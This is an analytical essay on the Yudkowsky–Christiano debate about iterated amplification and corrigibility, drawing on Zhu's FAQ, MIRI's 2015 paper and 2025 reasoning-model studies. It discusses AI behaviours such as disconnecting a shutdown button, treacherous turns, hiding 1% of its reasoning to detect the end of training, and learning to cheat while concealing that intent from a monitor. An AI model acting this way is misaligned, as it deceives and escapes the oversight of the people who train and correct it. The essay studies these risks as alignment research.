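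Yudkowsky attacked inspection more directly in a long comment under Zhu's FAQ. He thought that much of what makes people intelligent never appears in words. A person who can talk about Go but can't learn from playing it lacks part of general intelligence, so the overseers would have to inspect steps such as "learn an intuition for Go by playing Go". He argued that if they could tell which of those steps would together produce an intelligent and aligned system, they would already know how to build one.

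Christiano partly agreed, but pointed out that people might be able to tell which ways of thinking are safe without knowing which are effective. He suspected Yudkowsky had misread the proposal. His actual hope was that if an AI has learned how to cause a catastrophe, explaining how its action would cause one shouldn't be much harder. He imagined Yudkowsky answering "I doubt it" and himself replying "well that's the hope, it's complicated", which is a fair account of where they stood in 2018.

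### Evidence from reasoning models

Researchers can now test something close to Zhu's claim about honest explanations, because many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%.

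The result shows that a capable model can give a plausible account of its reasoning that leaves out what changed its answer. It doesn't show that audits fail, because nobody had trained these models for the kind of questioning Zhu describes.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues came closer to Zhu's proposal in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They trained a model on programming tasks where it could cheat, while a second model read its reasoning and penalised any sign that it intended to, much as Zhu's remedy includes punishing the AI for "thinking subversive thoughts". With enough of this training, the model learned to cheat without writing down the intention. Christiano could reasonably reply that the monitor was a weaker model reading text, whereas his overseer is supposed to be stronger than the AI and have some access to its internal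 workings. Still, the experiment is a strong reason not to train against an auditor that the AI can fool.

Training can also change what a model is trying to do. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) studied OpenAI's o3 at several points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions favoured the grader more.

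Christiano might not find this alarming in itself, since an approval-directed agent is supposed to do what its overseer would rate highly. If the overseer is wise and sees everything, earning high ratings is nearly as good as being aligned. But a model that optimises for the rating has no reason to behave well where the overseer can't see, and in that case the inequality above describes its behaviour quite accurately.

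### Whether training is neutral

In his comment under the FAQ, Yudkowsky named two main disagreements. The first is about *gradient descent*, the standard method of training a neural network, which repeatedly adjusts the network's weights slightly in the direction that reduces its error. The second, a separate problem, is whether an AI can learn to welcome correction.

People usually treat gradient descent as neutral, meaning it has no goals and favors networks only by their score. Yudkowsky accepted this, but argued that any process powerful enough to reproduce humanlike thinking from human-labelled examples would be too powerful to assume neutral.

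Christiano asked whether he meant that the neutrality of gradient descent was only "an artifact of its weakness", or that gradient descent is neutral but the sophisticated system it finds may not be. If the first worry is right, a stronger training process might push the new AI towards goals of its own. This is mainly a danger when an AI does the training, which Christiano expected only in the very long run. He said that in practice he was nearly always talking about gradient descent. The second worry is the analogy with evolution again, and it is harder to answer because a process with no goals can still produce a system that has them.

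Yudkowsky also expected a network trained to do X to mostly do it, but with some "weird squiggles" left in. He meant errors like those in image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to notice. Ordinary inputs rarely trigger such errors, but a powerful AI searching for unusual plans would produce unusual inputs. He thought some squiggles might grow into hidden processes with their own goals. An AI with these flaws would then help to train the next one. He thought the first AI would have to be very smart and dangerous to help at all, because a person with an IQ of 100 couldn't build an aligned person with an IQ of 140 even in a thousand years.

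Christiano said he didn't really know what squiggles were. If the AI does badly on unfamiliar inputs, developers can train it on those inputs and repeat until it does well. He thought the harder case was one where even a single mistake is too many, such as an AI that responds to a new situation by dismantling the system meant to correct it. There he hoped that a model could do its job while staying far from anything potentially catastrophic, and that developers could train for that wide margin rather than rely on an exact fit.

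This answer is stronger than it may seem, because staying far from a boundary is much easier than tracing it exactly. But a commenter doubted that it applies to an AI helping with a task as big as preventing nuclear war. Voting could correct occasional random errors in many small decisions, but not if the AI made the same kind of error in all of them. All the AI's reasoning about the task would also involve avoiding catastrophe, so there might be no separate region to stay away from.

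Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about the practical work. Yudkowsky expected "Project Chaos and Software Despair" to last much longer than six months. He cited generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes fakes and another tries to spot them, because researchers had taken years to stabilise them. Christiano answered that, according to their inventor, the networks had worked on the night he thought of them. Christiano didn't mind a lot of tinkering as long as the amount didn't grow with the cost of the AI and people could do it while AI was improving. He compared alignment to writing a cryptography library, which takes a lot of work at first but can then use longer keys as computers get faster.

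Christiano thought there was more than a one-in-three chance that alignment is this kind of task, and guessed that Yudkowsky was more than 90% confident that it isn't. The difference is real but smaller than the tone of their exchange suggests. He added that he wouldn't accept MIRI's position even if Yudkowsky completely convinced him on this point.

### A third guarantee

The scheme could still work when gradient descent produces some bad systems, provided the overseer catches them. Christiano hoped to show this by induction, proving that if one round is safe then the next one is too. He wanted every AI in the chain to have a performance guarantee, that it does its tasks well on average, and a control guarantee, that it never works against its operators.

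A commenter under the FAQ argued that the control and performance guarantees aren't enough. When an amplified group with both guarantees trains a new AI, it has to notice if the training introduces a harmful aim. The control guarantee covers only the group's own behaviour, and the performance guarantee covers only its average results, so the group could still miss an obscure kind of harm. The commenter proposed a third guarantee, that the group can detect any violation of the control guarantee in every AI it will have to check, and any failure of those AIs to detect such violations in turn.

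Christiano replied that the performance guarantee already covers detection, because one of the group's tasks is to find an input on which the new AI would behave badly, if one exists. The commenter gave the counterexample that a group might find such inputs for almost every possible AI but fail on the one it is training. Christiano answered that about half of the group's tasks would be to check the current AI repeatedly, so a group that kept failing at this couldn't be doing well on average. The commenter thanked him and said his thinking was finally starting to make sense.

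Repeated checks are supposed to turn an average guarantee into a nearly absolute one. If each check has a 10% chance of finding a flaw and the checks are independent, 50 checks will miss it only about 0.5% of the time. But if the group has no way of understanding the flaw, no number of checks will find it. Christiano's argument requires the checking to be "not too hard" for an AI to learn, and he said that if developers have no way to train a model to be certifiably safe, "we are just screwed anyway." His argument therefore still depends on the commenter's third guarantee, now as a condition on how hard the task is, and Zhu's audits depend on the same condition.

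Another commenter described the kind of AI that such checks would have to catch. It spends 99% of its thinking on doing exactly what its operators want and a well-hidden 1% on working out whether it is still in training, so that it can turn against them once it isn't. The commenter believed that overseers would need to understand the AI's internals completely to find that 1%.

Christiano agreed that this was the threat but disagreed about the remedy. Testers have advantages that nobody has once the AI is in use. They can set the network's internal activity however they like, for example to what it would be if the network had concluded that training was over. They can also look for anything remotely suspicious, without waiting for an actual betrayal. Gradient descent shapes only what the network uses in training, so a hidden plan probably has to rely on parts that are active then, and testers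 can examine those parts. He thought testers needed to be much more likely to find a dangerous input, if one exists, than the AI is to encounter it later. This standard is less demanding than complete understanding, but it is unclear how anyone would know they had met it.

### How Cotra and Shah put it

One of Cotra's conditions is that distillation preserves alignment "without introducing any misaligned optimization". This describes the danger in general terms, and a careful reader could see where a critic might object. But in the same condition she wrote that developers would use "narrow safe learning techniques", thereby assuming the safety that Yudkowsky questioned. She didn't explain how a system trained only to copy a helpful assistant could acquire other aims, so a newcomer would probably have thought the main risk was a poor copy.

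Zhu gives the danger more prominence. The first open problem on Zhu's list is how to make oversight reliable enough to keep "subversive subagents" from arising during distillation, and Zhu adds that the open problems might be extraordinarily difficult. But the list comes at the end of a long FAQ, well after the confident answer about audits.

Shah lists the objection separately, as his fourth item. He reports that Christiano wants to use big unaligned neural networks to imitate humans, so "we have to worry about the possibility of adversarial behavior." He then describes the competing predictors and says they would need millions of samples per unaligned agent, "which is prohibitively expensive."

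Yudkowsky's main argument was that the scheme needs a trustworthy superintelligence before it can begin. Shah softens this into a possibility to worry about. The item doesn't mention the dilemma, so a reader wouldn't learn that Yudkowsky thought the plan was circular.

Shah also states Yudkowsky's estimate as a fact, leaving out two hedges. Yudkowsky had written that he could be wrong about needing so many samples for each predictor. He had also noted that, after five more minutes of thought, he might have found a more efficient method using generative adversarial networks, though it wouldn't work for imperfect imitations. A reader of Shah's version would therefore see a firm number that neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano was sure of, for a method that Christiano had largely given up.

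Shah accurately reports that Christiano was no longer optimistic about the competing predictors, preferred other techniques, and could see ways to reduce the number of samples. This makes clear that the calculation didn't settle the matter. But Shah links to the other techniques without describing them, so a subscriber who didn't follow the link wouldn't know what they were.

His opinion is also confusing. He says the second and third items worry him most, but then discusses "having to train a by-default unaligned neural net to imitate aligned agents" as though it were the third. In his list, the third item is the difficulty of exact imitation and the untrusted network is the fourth, so a reader who went by the numbers would conclude that the untrusted network worried him less.

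His comments on it are more useful than the item itself. He was somewhat optimistic about informed oversight if researchers had strong tools for seeing inside networks, but much less so if they also needed techniques such as formal verification, which he doubted would work for very large systems. His optimism therefore depends largely on whether overseers can understand what they see inside the network, which he never mentions in his summary of the objection.

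## Whether an AI can learn to welcome correction

The second main disagreement Yudkowsky named in his comment under Zhu's FAQ was about corrigibility. Christiano relies on corrigibility to stop small errors from building up as the loop repeats. Yudkowsky thought corrigibility might be simple to describe yet extremely hard to train into a very intelligent AI.

### Two meanings of the word

MIRI's meaning comes from a paper that Yudkowsky co-wrote. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, start from the point that an agent with a goal normally has a reason to resist changes to it, because a changed agent would do less to achieve it. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with correction despite this default incentive. At the least, it should:

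1. tolerate, and preferably help with, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off;
2. not manipulate or deceive them;
3. repair safety measures that break, or at least report the damage;
4. preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it builds new agents.

They studied a miniature version of the problem, in which an AI has a shutdown button. The AI gets one score for doing its job and another for shutting down when someone presses the button. Suppose the job is worth 10 points, shutting down is worth 2, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. If the AI leaves the button alone, it can expect

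0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 points.

If the AI can disconnect its shutdown button by giving up one point, it gets 9, so it does. If the programmers raise the score for shutting down to 20, the AI expects 15 points from leaving the button alone and 20 from making sure somebody presses it, so it might deliberately do something alarming. Setting both scores to 10 removes both incentives, but the AI then has no reason to fix a broken button, because its score is the same whether or not anyone presses it. Soares and colleagues examined several proposals, could not show that any of them met all their requirements, and called the problem wide open.

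They also warned against building an AI that wants to resist and then trying to restrain it. A penalty for deception, for example, gives the AI a reason to look for kinds of deception that the penalty doesn't cover. They compared this to adding a refrigerating element to fix a toaster that burns bread. The warning applies fairly directly to the harsh punishments in Zhu's audits.

Christiano uses "corrigible" more broadly. In his own *Corrigibility* (2017), he calls an AI corrigible if it helps him find out whether he built the right AI, correct any mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing, and keep control of his resources. He credits Yudkowsky with introducing the concept. But his AI has no separate scores to balance, because it acts on its overseer's short-term preferences. It turns off when told to "because that's what the overseer prefers."

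The two lists overlap a lot, and the more important difference is where the good behaviour comes from. MIRI's researchers imagined an agent that already has a goal and looked for a way to remove its reasons to resist correction, while Christiano imagined an agent with no long-term goal of its own to protect. If developers can build such an agent, the problem with the button mostly disappears, but Yudkowsky doubted that training would produce one.

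### The ravine and the balance beam

In question 1.3.1 of *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, Zhu asks what happens if a well-meaning assistant delegates to another well-meaning assistant, and so on for 100 layers. Zhu agrees that the last assistant would probably have an extremely distorted idea of what the operator wants. So each round has to preserve something closer to alignment plus extreme caution about whether the AI is aligned and cautious enough. An AI with this property asks its overseer when it is unsure what the overseer would approve of.

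Zhu uses two of Christiano's intuitions to address whether corrigibility could become distorted too. The first is that corrigibility has a simple core that should be easy to give to powerful AI systems. The second is that corrigibility is robust, because agents that are somewhat corrigible want to become more so.

Christiano argues for the second intuition in his post. An ordinary agent wants successors that share its own preferences, so it passes on any mistakes in them. A corrigible agent wants its successors to share the overseer's preferences. Even if it knows these only roughly, it knows that the overseer would want it to understand them better. Christiano calls this a "broad basin of attraction", meaning many starting points lead to the same acceptable result. He compares the AI systems to people walking along the bottom of a ravine, whereas most people picture them on a balance beam.

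Suppose each round introduces two points of error. Without correction, 100 rounds add 200 points. If each AI also finds and removes half of the error present, the total settles at about two points, whether it started at zero or 50. This requires each AI to be able to find the errors and to want to remove them. If an error makes the next AI less willing to do so, that AI removes less than half, and the total can start to grow again.

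A commenter in another LessWrong discussion described how that might happen. An AI devoted to the person it serves decides that it will always help them unless they someday try to hurt somebody else it cares about. The exception seems harmless because the AI doesn't expect it to come up, but the AI is no longer corrigible. The commenter admitted that this was a made-up story about a humanlike AI, and added, fairly, that the argument for the broad basin seemed to be one too. The commenter also wondered whether an AI that is "95% corrigible" might really be 0% corrigible, and thought a definition under which such an AI helps people fix the remaining 5% would be very useful.

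Christiano didn't claim to have proved much. He warned at the top of the post that it was rambling, and he accepted that some small changes to a mind would make it stop being corrigible. He also granted that if an AI has to learn corrigibility, it can fail to do so, and corrigibility can't protect against that failure. Zhu reports these limits fairly well. The FAQ warns that a corrigible agent that "goes insane" doesn't stay corrigible. It also says that Christiano would be far more pessimistic about his whole agenda if corrigibility turned out not to be learnable or robust.

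### Caution and truth-seeking

Zhu offers two comparisons for readers who don't share Christiano's intuitions. The first is with people who are extremely cautious about whether they are helping. They want to know more ways that things can go wrong and to get better at noticing them, which makes them more cautious still.

That is plausible, but wanting to help people is different from letting them overrule you. A doctor who is terrified of harming her patients might check everything twice and also refuse to let a patient go home. Similarly, a very cautious AI might resist being turned off because it worries about what would happen to its operators without it. To avoid this, the AI has to trust its operators' judgment over its own, at least about whether it should keep running, and this deference is what the comparison was supposed to make plausible.

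Zhu's second comparison is with "epistemically corrigible" people, who care deeply about the truth, know that they have biases and blind spots, and look for ways to remove them. Over time, both their beliefs and their methods for forming beliefs become more accurate. Zhu's corrigible assistant is like this, except that it tries to help its operator rather than find the truth. Since many people can learn some version of the trait, Zhu thinks it is probably not too complicated for a powerful AI.

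Some people do welcome correction, and their good habits seem to reinforce each other. But failed predictions also help them notice false beliefs. An AI assistant learns what its operator wants mainly from what the operator says and does, and a capable assistant can influence both.

The comparison also has a more basic problem, which is that intelligence tends to strengthen the trait Zhu uses as an illustration but, in Yudkowsky's view, tends to destroy the trait being illustrated. True beliefs are useful for almost any goal, so an intelligent agent has a reason to improve its beliefs whatever it wants. It has no such general reason to defer to somebody else, and for many goals deferring is a disadvantage.

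### Believing that 51 is prime

Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility*, which Christiano assumed Yudkowsky had written, suggests that corrigibility may have a compact central principle that would be the same if aliens were building the AI. The AI would reason as if it were incomplete and deferred to an outside force. In the comment under the FAQ, Yudkowsky said that corrigibility is probably simpler than the whole of human values. But he objected that an AI would be very unlikely to learn it from human-labelled examples, because deference is "anti-natural" to capable thinking.

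Yudkowsky distinguished the difficulty of getting an AI to defer to correction from the ordinary difficulty of giving it the right goal. A capable mind could have any of a huge number of goals and would tend to keep whichever one it had, so developers have to supply information about which goal they want. The AI's reasoning doesn't push against that goal in particular, but Yudkowsky thought it would push against deference.

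Yudkowsky's main example is a superintelligence that believes 51 is prime, although 3 × 17 = 51. It acts on this belief even to its own disadvantage and refuses to fix it, but can otherwise learn and improve itself. He thought such a mind was possible and even fairly simple to describe. But suppose it has to pack 51 apples into three equal boxes. It must either fail at this easy task or put 17 in each without concluding that 51 isn't prime. The same problem comes up wherever 51 does, and the better the mind is at noticing connections, the more of them it has to ignore.

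Developers might try to train an AI to believe that 51 is prime by labelling the answers they think would be correct if it were. Yudkowsky thought this would almost certainly fail, and described it as "trying to lift 10 pounds of weirdness with an ounce of understanding". He believed that training deference poses the same kind of problem, because almost any detailed way of thinking leads to not deferring. He also thought that a pattern of behaviour is hard to preserve through large increases in intelligence unless it can be expressed as a utility function, a score that the agent tries to maximise.

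He gave several analogies:

- Natural selection produced humans, but humans don't defer to it.
- If people met a bizarre alien that ate babies, they wouldn't want to defer to it. Giving them a strong feeling of respect for the alien wouldn't fix this, because they would still have their own ways of thinking, and those wouldn't imply deference if they became more intelligent and thought it through.
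- Someone raised to defer to the Bible might still have great faith at 20, but if their intelligence kept increasing, Yudkowsky expected their way of forming beliefs to "explode" at some point.

He meant the religious example only to illustrate that a way of thinking with an odd exception in it may not survive a large increase in intelligence, and he worried that readers would take it as a prediction that AI would lose faith in its operators. He could imagine a person with an IQ of 100 deferring to the baby-eating aliens. He found this harder to imagine at an IQ of 1,000, when the person has an exact model of the aliens and is rewriting their own mind. He was also sceptical that deferential agents could reach that level in small steps, each building a slightly smarter deferential agent.

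The example of 51 makes the objection clear, but it is also somewhat misleading. The belief that 51 is prime is false, so anyone who learns enough arithmetic will find evidence against it, whereas no fact refutes a wish to leave people in control. A later commenter in the thread made this point, and said that some humans hold values like this and don't automatically lose them as they get smarter. The commenter also thought that Yudkowsky had mixed up two claims: that adults with settled values wouldn't defer to a strange alien, which is easy to believe, and that they wouldn't defer even if somebody had trained them to do so from childhood, which is much less obvious.

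Part of the objection still holds, though. If an AI has another aim, deferring will sometimes get in the way of it, much as the belief about 51 gets in the way of packing apples. The AI then has a repeated reason to find a way around its deference, even though nothing has shown that deference is a mistake. The objection is therefore strongest against an AI whose deference restricts its own ambitions, and weaker against the kind Christiano wanted, which has no such ambitions.

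### Which question Christiano was answering

Christiano replied that there was a "basic unclarity/equivocation" about what they were trying to do. He was interested in two questions about corrigibility:

1. Can people combine agents into a stronger agent without introducing new incorrigible optimisation?
2. How much bigger does a model have to be if it must behave corrigibly on all inputs as well as do its task?

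Christiano thought Yudkowsky was mostly asking a different question, which is how likely a model trained to be corrigible in one situation is to stay corrigible in a new one. He said he didn't care about that question, because in more than four years he hadn't seriously discussed relying on this sort of generalisation. When somebody later asked why, he said "don't care" was much too strong. He did care whether corrigibility generalised, but his agenda was meant to work under more pessimistic assumptions.

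This is a good reply to the story about the IQ of 1,000. Yudkowsky describes a person who learns to defer and then becomes far more intelligent without further training, whereas Christiano planned to keep training and testing the AI as it improved. But the reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because anti-naturalness also affects the second question. If deference conflicts with capable thinking in many places, a model may need a lot of extra capacity to be both deferential and capable. Neither man estimated how much. Researchers could try to measure it by training models of different sizes on the same task, with and without the requirement to accept correction.

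Christiano agreed that any safe way to amplify an AI could probably also produce a safe AI without the loop, though very inefficiently, and that this was a good reason to expect amplification to be hard. His best guess was that this accounted for half of the disagreement, and that the other half was about whether anything like gradient descent could produce an AI that never fails catastrophically.

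Another questioner asked whether developers would need a clear concept of agency before they could train an AI to be corrigible. Christiano thought they wouldn't, and compared the task to building an object that the wind will push. The builder needs to know enough about wind to design a sail, but doesn't need a complete definition of wind or to give the object one. This reasoning is less reassuring for an AI than for a sail, because people can test a sail in the wind they are going to use, while an AI may behave differently when it faces a real opportunity to escape control.

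### Zhu's own doubt

Zhu was the commenter who described an AI that keeps 1% of its thinking hidden. The Alignment Forum page *All of zhukeepa's Comments + Replies* includes that comment and an earlier one from the same exchange. In the earlier comment, Zhu suspected that there was a broad basin of "seeming corrigible until you can perform a treacherous turn", but no broad basin of true corrigibility. A *treacherous turn* is when an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns against its operators once it can get away with it.

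Zhu thought things might be fine if the overseer could reliably detect incorrigible thinking, but didn't see how the scheme could work if the overseer examined only the AI's justifications and something like its inner speech. The FAQ's audits examine justifications. Zhu wrote the FAQ to explain Christiano's views, so these doubts don't contradict it, but readers who stopped before the comments would not have learned that Zhu had serious doubts about the audits.

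Zhu also applied the example of 51 to Christiano's second question, arguing that if it is very hard to train a model that believes 51 is prime and also performs well, then for the same reasons it should be very hard to train one that is both corrigible and capable. This was a better use of the example than Yudkowsky's because it directly addressed the question Christiano said he cared about.

Christiano answered that an AI waiting for a chance to betray its operators isn't in the basin. The basin protects against gradual decline, so only a distinct event, such as a treacherous turn, can push an AI out of it. Whether testers can prevent that event is a separate question. The distinction is useful, but it makes the claim about the basin narrower than the FAQ's statement that corrigibility "is robust" suggests. It answers the problem of 100 layers of slight misunderstanding, but not Yudkowsky's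 worry about hidden aims.

Zhu also worried that a well-meaning AI might not recognise which of its decisions were important. Christiano replied that simple reasoning about irreversibility and resources would mostly be enough. He argued that an AI doesn't need much philosophical skill to see that an agreement binding all its future behaviour is important, even if it needs a lot to judge the agreement. He thought Zhu was imagining an AI that was "really smart in some ways and implausibly dumb in others."

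### What the FAQ did for the argument

Christiano and Yudkowsky had disagreed about corrigibility before the FAQ appeared. Christiano described their differences in a postscript to his 2017 post. He wrote that Yudkowsky thought nobody should rely on a solution too complicated for people to formalise and check for themselves. Otherwise an AI might seem corrigible while less intelligent than people, then behave in extreme ways when it reconsidered the same principle at a higher level of intelligence.

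Yudkowsky worked out the argument about 51 and anti-natural thinking in response to the FAQ. He began his comment by saying the FAQ made it sound as though he and Christiano disagreed about whether corrigibility has a simple core that survives large increases in intelligence. He didn't want to spend much time on this until he knew whether Christiano endorsed the FAQ.

Zhu's wording probably helped Yudkowsky say where he disagreed. Christiano's postscript had treated Yudkowsky's intuition that corrigibility is simple as much the same as Christiano's own intuition that it is easy to learn. Zhu put both ideas into one short sentence, about a simple core that "should be easy for humans to impart". Yudkowsky could then accept that the core is simple and reject that it is easy to impart, so the FAQ cleared up some confusion, as it was meant to. When someone on LessWrong later asked why Yudkowsky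 doesn't consider corrigibility natural, the answer was a link to his comment under the FAQ.

The FAQ explains the disagreement less well. Its imaginary questioner says only that the intuitions are hard to share and that the idea "still seems really fishy", without explaining how it might fail. Zhu couldn't have included the argument Yudkowsky made later, but an earlier version was in the postscript of a post the FAQ links to. Zhu could have explained the dispute in one sentence by saying that Yudkowsky also expected a simple core but doubted that an AI could safely learn it. Zhu also uses "corrigibility" without saying that MIRI had defined it differently, so readers who knew the 2015 paper might reasonably have wondered why Christiano thought a wide-open problem should be easy.

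Cotra's introduction doesn't discuss corrigibility, which makes Christiano's scheme look more fragile than he thought it was. She requires every round to preserve alignment, so a reader will naturally assume that any slip carries over to the next AI. Christiano's post on corrigibility comes immediately before hers in the November 2018 series and gave readers some context that those who had found her introduction in March didn't have.

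Shah knew by then that people were confusing the two senses. In an April 2018 issue of his newsletter, he judged that one critic had misunderstood Christiano's version of corrigibility. A month later, he summarized Yudkowsky's critique and included four challenges, but none of them concerned corrigibility. Subscribers who relied on that summary would not have known that Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about it.

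The word "corrigibility" caused confusion again in late 2021, when Shah and Yudkowsky discussed an earlier debate between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, another AI researcher. In Shah's summary of the debate, Ngo suggests that an AI could make effective plans that aim for a property of the plans themselves, such as corrigibility, rather than an outcome in the world. Yudkowsky had said in 2018 that similar behaviour would be hard to preserve as an AI grew more intelligent. For "corrigibility", Shah refers readers to a December 2018 issue of the newsletter that links to Christiano's post, so those who looked it up would probably have found Christiano's meaning rather than MIRI's. In the LessWrong comments on the discussion, one person quoted a definition, and another said it didn't capture what Yudkowsky, Soares or Christiano meant.

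### Correction as the only goal

If an AI's other aims give it reasons to resist correction, developers could try giving it no other aims. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposed this in 2024 under the name "Corrigibility as Singular Target", or CAST. Potham (2025) and a co-author at MIRI recommend it for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies adapt to many uses. The AI's only objective would be to empower a particular person to guide and correct it. It would do useful work because that person wanted the work done, and it would get no separate reward for finishing.

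Harms tentatively agrees with Christiano about the basin. He expects an AI that is almost corrigible to help people make it more so, because corrigibility is one of very few useful goals that an AI wouldn't protect from change. But he disagrees that corrigibility will emerge automatically in systems trained to satisfy people's immediate preferences. In a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin, he argued that nearly all current training also rewards models for persisting, acquiring resources and not being shut down. If Harms is right, Christiano may be correct about what happens inside the basin but still have no reliable way to get an AI into it.

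Other researchers have attacked both parts of this position. *Simplifying Corrigibility*, a reply to Harms, recommends reducing the concept to a bare minimum and solving that first. It also argues that getting an AI to build only corrigible agents, the fourth requirement in the 2015 paper, isn't anti-natural. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) describes the basin as an abstract picture of ordinary engineering, in which people test a system, find a problem, understand it and design a fix. Corrigibility matters because an AI without it has reasons to interfere with this work. One reason to agree that the picture misleads is that even when an AI cooperates, the engineers still have to find and understand the problem.

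*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025) presents MIRI's case through two imaginary pills. Someone who dislikes spinach could happily take a pill that made them enjoy it, because their only objection to spinach is that they don't enjoy it. The same person would refuse a pill that made them want to murder people, even if they would then enjoy the murders, because they object to the murders themselves. An AI that cared about its goal the way this person cares about not murdering would resist having the goal changed. Christiano in effect hopes to build an AI that would accept every correction as readily as the person takes the spinach pill.

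There is some evidence that training can produce this attitude in very simple agents. In one recent method, an agent predicts how much reward it would get if it could prevent a change to its goal without penalty, and it receives that same amount if it accepts the change. This is the idea of setting both scores to 10, except that the number comes from the agent's own predictions. In two experiments in grid worlds (small simulated maps made of squares), agents learned such goals and behaved as the researchers intended. But agents this simple can't do much of the reasoning that Yudkowsky thought would undermine deference.

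Large language models are a more relevant test. In the comments on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a reader quoted an Arbital passage about when the shutdown button problem should become urgent. It says that once an AI realises it runs on a computer and can't act if the computer is off, it can be expected by default to start looking for ways to prevent being turned off. The reader thought that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, clearly met this description, and invited anyone to predict that it would try to hack into Anthropic to stop its retirement.

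The challenge is fair because it tests Arbital's stated threshold. If models past that threshold let their developers retire them, either the threshold was too low or resistance isn't the default for AI systems trained in this way. The result would be weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's 2018 argument, which was about minds far more intelligent than people. It would hardly affect Zhu's doubt, since an AI waiting for a better opportunity would also let its developers retire a version of itself that it couldn't realistically save.

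## The objection to the scheme as a whole, and who checked the summaries

Each objection so far concerns one part of Christiano's scheme, such as the imitation or the training. Yudkowsky also objected to the scheme as a whole, and he made this "global" objection in the first paragraph of the critique MIRI published. When he raised a difficulty, Christiano usually had an answer, but Yudkowsky thought the answer made some other difficulty worse. He couldn't see any "consistent simultaneous setting of the variables where this whole scheme works."

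### How one answer undoes another

Imitation is the clearest example. An exact imitation requires an AI too powerful to trust, so developers settle for a rougher one, which may lack the intelligence or goodness that made imitation worthwhile. Christiano planned to make up for this with a smarter overseer. But that overseer is a group of earlier copies, so it exists only if amplification works, which requires those copies to behave well.

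Christiano hoped to escape this circle by starting with a weak system, but then every part has to succeed in every round. He acknowledged this after naming the methods he hoped would make a trained AI reliable, adding in brackets that "all of it requires amplification + the induction."

Yudkowsky saw the same trouble with other choices. Giving each worker only a day keeps the number of examples manageable but limits what the worker can learn. Isolating the learning AI protects people from manipulation but stops the AI from requesting the examples it would learn most from, so it probably needs more examples overall.

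Yudkowsky writes D for the amount of imperfection in an imitation. Suppose that anything more exact than a takes too powerful an AI, and that a copy stays good only if its imperfection is at most b. The scheme then needs

a ≤ D ≤ b,

which is impossible if a is greater than b. If a is 5% and b is 1%, developers can truthfully say that they could make the imitation cheap enough, and also that they could make it good enough, but no single D does both. These numbers are made up, and D is a simplification because the kind of error matters as well as the amount. In these terms, Christiano's plan is to raise b by using oversight to keep rough copies harmless.

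Yudkowsky later made the same complaint about optimistic plans in general, in a conversation from late 2021 that MIRI published as *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022). He said people talk about an AI that just helps humans without specifying what it does. They imagine it handing over complete recipes for advanced nanotechnology when asked how powerful it is, but giving a mathematician a hint about a proof when asked how safe it is. Both answers are reasonable, but they describe different AIs. He thought anyone who fully specified a plan would find that it couldn't have all the properties they wanted.

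This is a good test for any plan, but it doesn't prove that Christiano's plan fails. To prove that, Yudkowsky would have to rule out every possible setting, and he had tried only those he could think of or had heard about. He often argued against several versions because he wasn't sure which one Christiano meant, and Christiano thanked him for giving him the benefit of the doubt. Still, one complete description would have answered the objection, and Christiano's replies don't quite provide one. His plan for keeping rough imitations harmless comes closest, but it depends on solving two problems he called hard and on the assumption that amplification works.

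### What Yudkowsky wanted to see

Near the end of the critique, Yudkowsky listed what he would have to believe before he took a practical interest in the scheme:

1. Before some other AI ends the world, developers can build AIs powerful enough to learn the imitations, including imitations of groups that are themselves made of imitations.
2. Both kinds of imitation keep the goodness of the people they copy, despite being imperfect.
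3. Groups of imitations are capable enough to perform a *pivotal act*, meaning something drastic enough to stop other people's AI from destroying the world, and the members' good intentions guide what the group does.
4. Developers can either trust a single AI to do the imitating or get faithful imitations out of many AIs they don't trust.

He also said the last option should need only about 100 people whom developers have cleared as trustworthy, and he called even that "a huge damned ask". It should slow the project by a factor of about 20, not a million. A scheme that used millions of people would need a trustworthy government to run it, and he didn't believe in such governments. He worried that arguing about this would make the dispute look political when his main objections were technical.

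Christiano agreed that the disagreement was almost entirely technical. He was stricter than Yudkowsky on speed and thought even a tenfold slowdown was "almost totally doomed," probably because they wanted different things from the AI. Christiano told AI Impacts in 2019 that he cared more about aligned AI keeping up with unaligned AI, while MIRI was more willing to settle for an AI that does one thing. Yudkowsky's third condition asks for one decisive act. A scheme could meet that condition and still be too slow for Christiano, or it could produce competitive assistants and never perform such an act.

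A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the MIRI post worked through some of these conditions. On the second, the commenter recalled a thought experiment from a discussion with Christiano, in which people try their hardest to be competent, obedient assistants to aliens. Christiano thought the aliens could train them to help with a pivotal act without causing a catastrophe. The commenter had doubted this, because people might first have to learn a great deal about alien life, but later warmed to the idea, reasoning that there aren't many ways to destroy a civilisation and most are fairly easy to spot in advance. This is a decent argument that rough imitations could be safe enough if they are trying to help. It doesn't cover the third condition, which the commenter found the hardest to believe.

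### Rejecting the plan and funding its author

Yudkowsky concluded that the scheme can't produce a powerful aligned AI "unless you already have an aligned superintelligence". He distinguished this from the milder claim that the scheme needed some further insights to work in practice. He thought people who tried it would never get started if they waited for enough computing power and human examples. If they instead used weak AIs to imitate people, the scheme would fail, and if they used a superintelligence, it would kill them.

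Yudkowsky then praised Christiano's work, recommended that donors give Christiano as much money as he could use, and said he wished Christiano knew how to use more. This was consistent with his objection, because he thought any idea that squarely addressed part of the problem was a large and unusual achievement, even if it created other difficulties. He considered the point about trustworthy imitation such an idea. He also admitted that he couldn't point to any MIRI paper that works to align an AGI.

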